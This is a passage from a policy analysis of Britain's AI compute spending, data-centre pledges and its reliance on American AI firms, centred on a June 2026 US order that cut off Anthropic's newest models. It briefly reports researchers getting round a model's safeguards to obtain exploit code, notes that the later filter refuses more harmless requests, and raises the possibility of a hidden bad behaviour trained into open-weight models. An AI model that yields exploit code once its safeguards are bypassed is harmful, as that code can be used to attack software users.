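Each start-up can get up to a million GPU hours, or about eight days' use of the whole of Isambard-AI, which is generous for a specialised model. In return, the fund obtained a right of first refusal on future investment in "a number of" the six, so the public may share in their success if the fund chooses to invest. The others apparently got free computing without granting even that right. Odyssey also has operations in California, which shows how hard it is to decide what counts as a British company.

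By June the unit had received more than 200 applications for over 67 million GPU hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI would need 17 months to supply that much even if it had no other users. The unit responded by doubling the compute set aside for start-ups. The autumn Budget added £60 million to the fund, according to Ingham's *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (2026). So far this is mostly evidence of demand, which is likely to be high because the compute is free. It will take years to find out whether the companies train good models, win customers and stay in Britain.

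### The AI Hardware Plan

In June 2026 the government turned to the chips themselves. Britain is unlikely to make the most advanced ones, but it is good at designing them. Arm, whose designs are in many leading AI chips, has its headquarters in Cambridge, and newer firms such as Fractile and OLIX are working on processors specialised for AI. Their difficulty is that nobody wants to be the first to buy an unproven chip. The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) tries to solve this by making the state an early customer. Its items add up as follows:

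| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| A new AIRR supercomputer that mixes different types of chip | £750 million |
| The state-owned British Business Bank's investment in a hardware fund led by Playground Global, an American investor | up to £150 million |
| Research, prototypes and testing | £120 million |
| Training chip designers and other specialists | £80 million |
| Research on hardware security | £18 million |

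The supercomputer accounts for two-thirds of the roughly £1.1 billion total. It costs the same as the Edinburgh supercomputer but is a separate machine. Because it is part of the AIRR, its cost may overlap with the £1 billion already in the Compute Roadmap.

£400 million of the £750 million is for specialised chips. The first £150 million is an advance market commitment, a promise to buy new chips for inference (running a finished model to answer questions or do tasks). A small company can show such a promise to investors before it has a product to sell. The commitment seems a better use of limited money than buying more standard Nvidia chips, but it is riskier, because researchers may end up with hardware that is awkward to program, and foreign firms can presumably compete for the orders.

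### Private data centres

Most of the compute in Britain will be private whatever happens to the AIRR. The government forecast in the roadmap that the country would need at least 6 gigawatts of AI-capable data centres by 2030, three times its total data-centre capacity in 2025. The Growth Zones are supposed to attract the largest data centres. Oxfordshire, North Wales, South Wales, the North East and Lanarkshire each have one, and the zones in Scotland and the North East get discounts on electricity. Each zone should reach 500 megawatts by 2030, and at least one should pass a gigawatt.

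During President Trump's state visit in September 2025, American technology companies pledged to invest about £31 billion, most of it from Microsoft. By January 2026 the government was crediting the Growth Zones with £28.2 billion of promised investment, and it counted a total of £68 billion in AI pledges in the year since the Action Plan.

Britain has built much less. *Inside the reality of Britain's data centre boom* (Alexander, 2026) mapped 154 operating data centres with a combined capacity of about 2.1 gigawatts. Most were under 10 megawatts, and only one, near Cardiff, was above 100. Established operators planned a further 5.3 gigawatts, mostly for completion by 2030, so Britain could reach its 6 gigawatts if these projects are built. But some will fail, and large American companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, dominate the planned capacity. Alexander also found that much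 of today's capacity is unused, though that doesn't prove the country has enough for AI, since older sites often lack the power and cooling that AI chips need.

Some of the announced sums were never firm commitments. Spotlight on Corruption, a campaign group, made a freedom of information request about the £20 billion that the government had advertised for the North East zone. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) reports that the figure was an official estimate of the investment needed to use the site's electricity supply. Ten large data centres there had planning permission before the zone existed. EuropeanPowell advised on the study and is not a neutral source, but the description of the £20 billion figure came from the government.

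The Guardian made a broader charge of "phantom investments". The technology department rejected it and said that AI had attracted more than £100 billion of private investment since Labour took office. But Capacity, a trade publication, reports that the department also acknowledged there was no contract behind a £1.9 billion investment. O'Malley (2026) argues in *The Guardian's data centre reporting is needlessly hysterical* that the newspaper's claims about data centres are "not exactly wrong" but leave out important context. Large building projects often start as estimates, and a government can reasonably publish those estimates if it labels them as such.

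Two of the best-known projects have since run into trouble. In April 2026 OpenAI paused Stargate UK, a data-centre project with Nscale and Nvidia, and blamed high energy costs. In October Microsoft confirmed that it had pulled out of Loughton, the site Starmer had held up as the country's largest, after British media reported that it would get no grid power until the 2030s. Microsoft said that Loughton was one site and that it was still working with Nscale, which is looking for another source of electricity.

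High electricity prices and long waits for a grid connection limit these projects. A 100-megawatt data centre running all year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours, so each extra £10 per megawatt-hour costs its owner nearly £9 million a year. The wait is probably the harder problem, because a government can subsidise bills straight away but substations take time to build.

Developers of speculative projects make the queue worse by requesting grid connections they may never use. *The UK power grid has a phantom data centre problem* (Khalili, 2026) reports that the energy regulator has been trying to keep these projects off the grid. Alongside the autumn Budget, the government published a draft policy that would let ministers, rather than local councils, decide on data centres above 100 megawatts, with a presumption in favour of consent. Faster planning would help in some places, though the obstacle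 at Loughton was the grid.

### What the money can and cannot buy

A securities filing in November 2026 disclosed that Anthropic alone had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is more than 180 times the combined British public commitments in the Compute Roadmap (£2 billion), the Hardware Plan (£1.1 billion) and the Sovereign AI Unit (£560 million). These total less than £3.7 billion, or about $4.8 billion, and some of the money may be counted twice.

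The comparison is rough because Anthropic's commitments run over many years and it will use much of the capacity to serve paying customers. But even if only a tenth of the money went on developing models, that would be nearly 19 times the total for everything on the British list, which also has to cover climate simulations, bursaries and shares in start-ups. Even the budget of more than £20 billion that British technology executives requested in September (Koopman, 2026, *'Resilience or reliance'*) would be about 3% of Anthropic's figure.

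Britain cannot train a competitive frontier model with public money on this scale, let alone a new one every few months. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, more or less accepted this in January 2026 when she said that "we shouldn't try to outrun the US or China" on data centres, according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*. Clifford had been more hopeful about British companies at the frontier, but he too thought the market alone would not fund a new challenger in the next few years. A British frontier laboratory would need private investment on an American scale, or several allied governments sharing the cost.

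Britain can still pursue less expensive aims. The AIRR is big enough to train specialised models in biology or materials science, where good data and expertise can matter more than the number of chips. The government could also run open-weight models on machines it controls, which would keep some essential services going if a foreign supplier withdrew. Running these models takes far less compute than training them. A British chip company can sell to frontier laboratories in America, so it doesn't need one at home.

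## How far Britain depends on American AI companies

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from using its two newest models, and the company switched both off for everyone for more than two weeks. American companies also supply most of Britain's AI chips, much of its cloud computing and a good part of the funding for its AI industry. Britain would feel the loss of cloud services within minutes, while a halt in chip supplies would do its damage more slowly.

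### Chips, cloud services, models and investment

Nvidia designs most of the chips that British AI runs on, and a Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures them. Other countries are in a similar position. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that University of Oxford researchers found that a single chip maker powers almost all AI infrastructure. If deliveries stopped, the machines already in Britain would keep working for years, but nobody could expand them. The obvious alternatives, AMD and Google, are American too. Fractile and OLIX hope to sell British designs, but they would still need a foreign factory, and a new factory for advanced chips takes years to build.

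A cloud cut-off would be much worse, because organisations rent computing from Amazon, Microsoft or Google for ordinary records and websites as well as for AI. UKTN's *The UK's AI future depends on more than compute* (2026), an opinion piece, puts the British government's contracts with large American technology companies at about £8 billion. Having the servers in Britain gives only limited protection. According to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026), Britain hosts around 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control of only about 0.1%, meaning control that no foreign company or government can override. The owners run the rest through a "control plane", the software that starts, stops and manages the machines. Amro Awad, one of the researchers, warned that servers on British soil could become unusable if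 the owners or their governments restricted access.

Moving a large department to another provider could easily take years. In June 2026 MPs called the reliance on a few suppliers an "unacceptable point of weakness", according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Bennett research referenced in House of Commons report* (2026). But a complete cloud cut-off is the least likely of these events, because it would badly damage a large export business and would be closer to economic warfare than to export policy.

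Frontier models are easier to replace, as long as only one company withdraws. A developer can switch an application from Claude to an OpenAI or Google model in days, though checking that it still works takes longer. If Washington blocked all the leading American models, Britain would have to use older or open-weight ones. Key (2026), in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, points out that frequent blocks would leave British companies that build on American models a step behind.

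If Britain lost American investment, existing AI services would keep running. But Britain would build fewer data centres, since American companies dominate the planned capacity, and some start-ups would shrink or leave. Investors from other countries could fill part of the gap and keep companies growing, though this would not make the companies British-owned. Japan's SoftBank already owns most of Arm, and in 2024 it led a funding round of more than $1 billion for Wayve, a London company that makes self-driving software.

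### The June 2026 cut-off

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general sale, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was only for trusted organisations defending software against attack. AISI helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

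On 12 June the US government barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in America and those working for Anthropic. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the order as, by several accounts, the first export control on specific AI models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

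The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got round Fable's safeguards. The model found several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had strong reason to play the problem down, but the American process does not inspire much confidence either. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not have to.

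Starmer's government spent the weekend lobbying for an exemption from the Anthropic ban. Stan (2026), in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*, cites the Telegraph's report that there was "zero chance" of one, and DW confirms that Washington refused. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that American officials thought any reversal would probably apply to every country. The original aim was reportedly to make Anthropic withdraw the models altogether. An exemption would also have been hard to apply because Anthropic would have had to determine who was British.

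The US government restored access for Americans first, allowing Anthropic to return Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on 26 June (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. SC Magazine UK links this to new nationality checks, but Anthropic's announcement mentions none. The announcement describes a new filter that blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the US government expanded early access to powerful new models, staff to help test them and computing power for its research.

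Anthropic gave foreign partners no date for access to Mythos 5, saying only that it was working with the US government to widen access. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing the model only in September, after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

The direct losses in Britain were probably small, because Fable had been on sale for only three days and hardly anyone can have come to depend on it. AISI had tested both models before launch, but ministers did not tell the House of Lords whether it could still use them during the ban. Politics in Washington had apparently been holding up British access even before there was a formal order. In April an Anthropic executive promised British banks an earlier version of Mythos within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within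 the Next Week* (2026). ThreatCluster's *UK banks still lack access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that they still did not have it at the end of May, and that Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, blamed political issues with the US administration.

Later in June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners. In July the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee cited both cases when it warned that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technology, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*.

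### Sovereignty as leverage

The most influential answer to this problem comes from the Tony Blair Institute, the former Labour prime minister's think tank. In June 2023 it proposed far more public compute and a national laboratory called Sentinel to research and test safe AI, in a paper from its *A New National Purpose* series. AISI now does some of what Sentinel was meant to do, and the AIRR is much larger. The institute was not solely responsible, because Sunak's government had announced the taskforce that became AISI two months before the paper came out. In 2025 the institute's strategy for AI infrastructure called for faster planning and better access to power for data centres, both of which the Growth Zones are supposed to provide.

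The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* argues that countries should not try to build everything at home, because self-sufficiency would cost too much, take too long and be impossible for most of them. It instead defines sovereignty as the ability to act strategically, "with agency and choice". A country that follows this advice specialises in a few areas and uses those strengths to bargain for what it lacks.

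Ministers now speak in much the same way. Baroness Lloyd of Effra told the Lords on 1 June that sovereignty means having the "capability, access and influence" Britain needs (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Two weeks later, during the cut-off, the government's spokesperson in the Lords spoke of supplying "technologies that no one else can live without" (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The government has refused on national security grounds to list the capabilities it considers sovereign, according to Pinsent Masons. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published list would show an adversary what to target, but it makes the policy very hard to judge. In March, Onwurah asked Narayan whether a large language model was critical and had to be British, which is the sort of question a strategy should settle.

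Critics of the institute point to its funding. Larry Ellison, co-founder of the American cloud and database company Oracle, has given or pledged it at least £257 million since 2021, according to a 2025 investigation by Lighthouse Reports and the New Statesman. Former staff told the reporters that the institute had promoted Oracle to governments. The institute replied that the two organisations are separate, and says it keeps its intellectual independence on policy. Its argument about cost is sound regardless of who funds the institute, but Oracle sells cloud services to governments and would gain if they stopped worrying about who owns their suppliers.

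June was an early test of the leverage argument, and Britain's leverage did not visibly help it. Arm's designs, DeepMind's researchers and AISI's expertise are all valuable to the United States, but Britain could not credibly threaten to withhold any of them over a dispute about one company's models. A British chip that American data centres could not do without would give Britain more leverage, but the start-ups that might make one are years away from that. After Anthropic left AISI out of testing in September, even the institute's own Keegan McBride called any British strategy that relied on AISI for more than two years "unserious".

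### Partnership with the American laboratories

The government has mainly tried to stay close to the companies. It signed a memorandum with Anthropic in February 2025. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, linked the agreement to plans for AI in public services. The government signed similar memorandums with OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. OpenAI agreed to explore investing in British infrastructure, and DeepMind offered British scientists priority access to some of its research tools.

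Relying on American AI companies gives Britain the best models now, at little public cost, and ministers hear early about coming developments. The companies employ researchers in London who might otherwise move to California, and some of them will start British firms. A country that avoided these companies would have worse tools and no obvious gain in security.

But none of the memoranda is legally binding, and even a binding one would not have helped in June, because Anthropic had to obey the order despite disagreeing with it, as any American company would. Its later promises to Washington also gave the US government even greater priority over everyone else. Close partnership protects Britain against a company's indifference, which has rarely been the problem, but not against orders from the US government.

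The companies profit from the policy and have hired two of the people who shaped it. Sunak has confirmed that his work for Anthropic will not include advice on specific British policies, according to the UK government's letter about his appointment. Clifford's job involves governments more directly, since he leads Anthropic's work with those outside North America as managing director for international affairs, according to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*.

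Clifford had chaired ARIA, the research funding agency, since 2022 and at first meant to stay. The science minister McDonald (2026) wrote to Onwurah that officials learned of the Anthropic job on 31 July and agreed safeguards in August, under which Clifford would keep out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic. The job became public on 2 September, Onwurah objected two days later, and on 6 September Clifford decided to resign so the new role would not distract from ARIA's work. He was to remain until 6 November. Until then, ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight.

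Darling (2026), in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI*, complained that British start-ups must now compete with the best-connected AI lobbyist in the country, who was supposed to be their champion. Anthropic said the two jobs did not conflict. There is no evidence that Clifford favoured the company while at ARIA. The officials' decision in August is harder to defend, because ARIA funds a good deal of AI research and its chair sees confidential plans, which the chair would still know about even if recused from a vote.

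### More money for British companies

The executives who asked for more than £20 billion in September want Britain to own much more of its AI. UKAI, a trade body for the industry, has warned that the country could become a "vassal state". Their best argument is that only ownership removes the US government's power to cut off Britain's access. British companies would also keep their profits and skilled staff at home, and public contracts could give them the early customers that American firms find more easily. Most of these advocates work for the kinds of companies that would receive the money, though that doesn't make their argument about access wrong.

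It is hard to decide what Britain should own. A data centre in Britain with American chips and an American owner would have made no difference in June, because Anthropic would have turned off the models running in it. Even a British owner with British chips would have needed another model to run. Much of the spending that ministers describe as sovereign therefore protects against other risks, such as a shortage of computing capacity or a rise in its price.

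Lord Tarassenko, a senior adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, told the Lords that the institute could lead a team to train a British model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". The model could use data from the BBC and the Met Office and would respect copyright. He declared his interest, since the institute would presumably get the grant. At that price the model would be far behind the frontier. It might be good enough to summarise documents or answer routine questions from the public, but free open-weight models can already do that. The case for a British model therefore depends on how much Britain values knowing exactly what went into the training.

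### Pooling with other middle powers

Several countries together might be able to afford a frontier model even if Britain alone can't. The Oxford researchers propose a consortium with partners such as Canada, France, Japan and South Korea, modelled on the CERN physics laboratory and the aircraft maker Airbus. If each member held a copy of the finished model, no single member could cut off the others. The consortium is the only one of the rival plans that could plausibly give Britain a frontier model outside Washington's control. The politics have become more favourable. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, responded to the June order by saying that countries would be at fault if they did not "build out and diversify", according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026).

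CERN is a poor guide for an AI consortium because it does not have to beat a competitor to market. Airbus did have a competitor, Boeing, and took about thirty years to overtake it. AI companies release new models every few months, but a consortium would first have to settle where the data centres go, who gets the contracts and which members may use the result for defence. It would still buy most of its chips from Nvidia, at least to begin with, so the US government could slow it down.

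As a smaller first step, governments could bargain together for access to American models. At the G7 summit in June, Emmanuel Macron led talks on giving "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). A group of important customers might get notice periods or guaranteed access for hospitals and cyber defenders. Its members would still depend on American models, but on better terms than Britain got by itself.

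### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are the only substitute already available, and no foreign government can take back a copy that a British organisation has downloaded. AISI found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. That lag makes little difference to most office work, but it is serious for a bank whose attackers are using the newest model they can get.

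The leading open-weight models are Chinese, and Tarassenko warned the Lords against relying on them. Running one on a British machine keeps the data in Britain, which largely removes the common worry about information leaking to Beijing. But a developer could still train a model to behave badly in circumstances that testers don't think to try, and the model's answers on Taiwan may reflect official Chinese views. The developer could also stop publishing new versions, and Britain's copy would then fall further behind. Cautious users can choose American or French open-weight models instead, though these are somewhat worse.

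British firms such as Doubleword, which helps customers run models on their own systems, would gain from such a policy, as would Nvidia, whichever model people chose. The public cost would be modest, because a department would need a backup only for services it could not do without. The department would have to choose a model, test it on the real work and reserve machines that no foreign company controls. In June, Anthropic's older models were a better fallback than such a backup would have been, but the backup would be worth having if a future order covered those models too.
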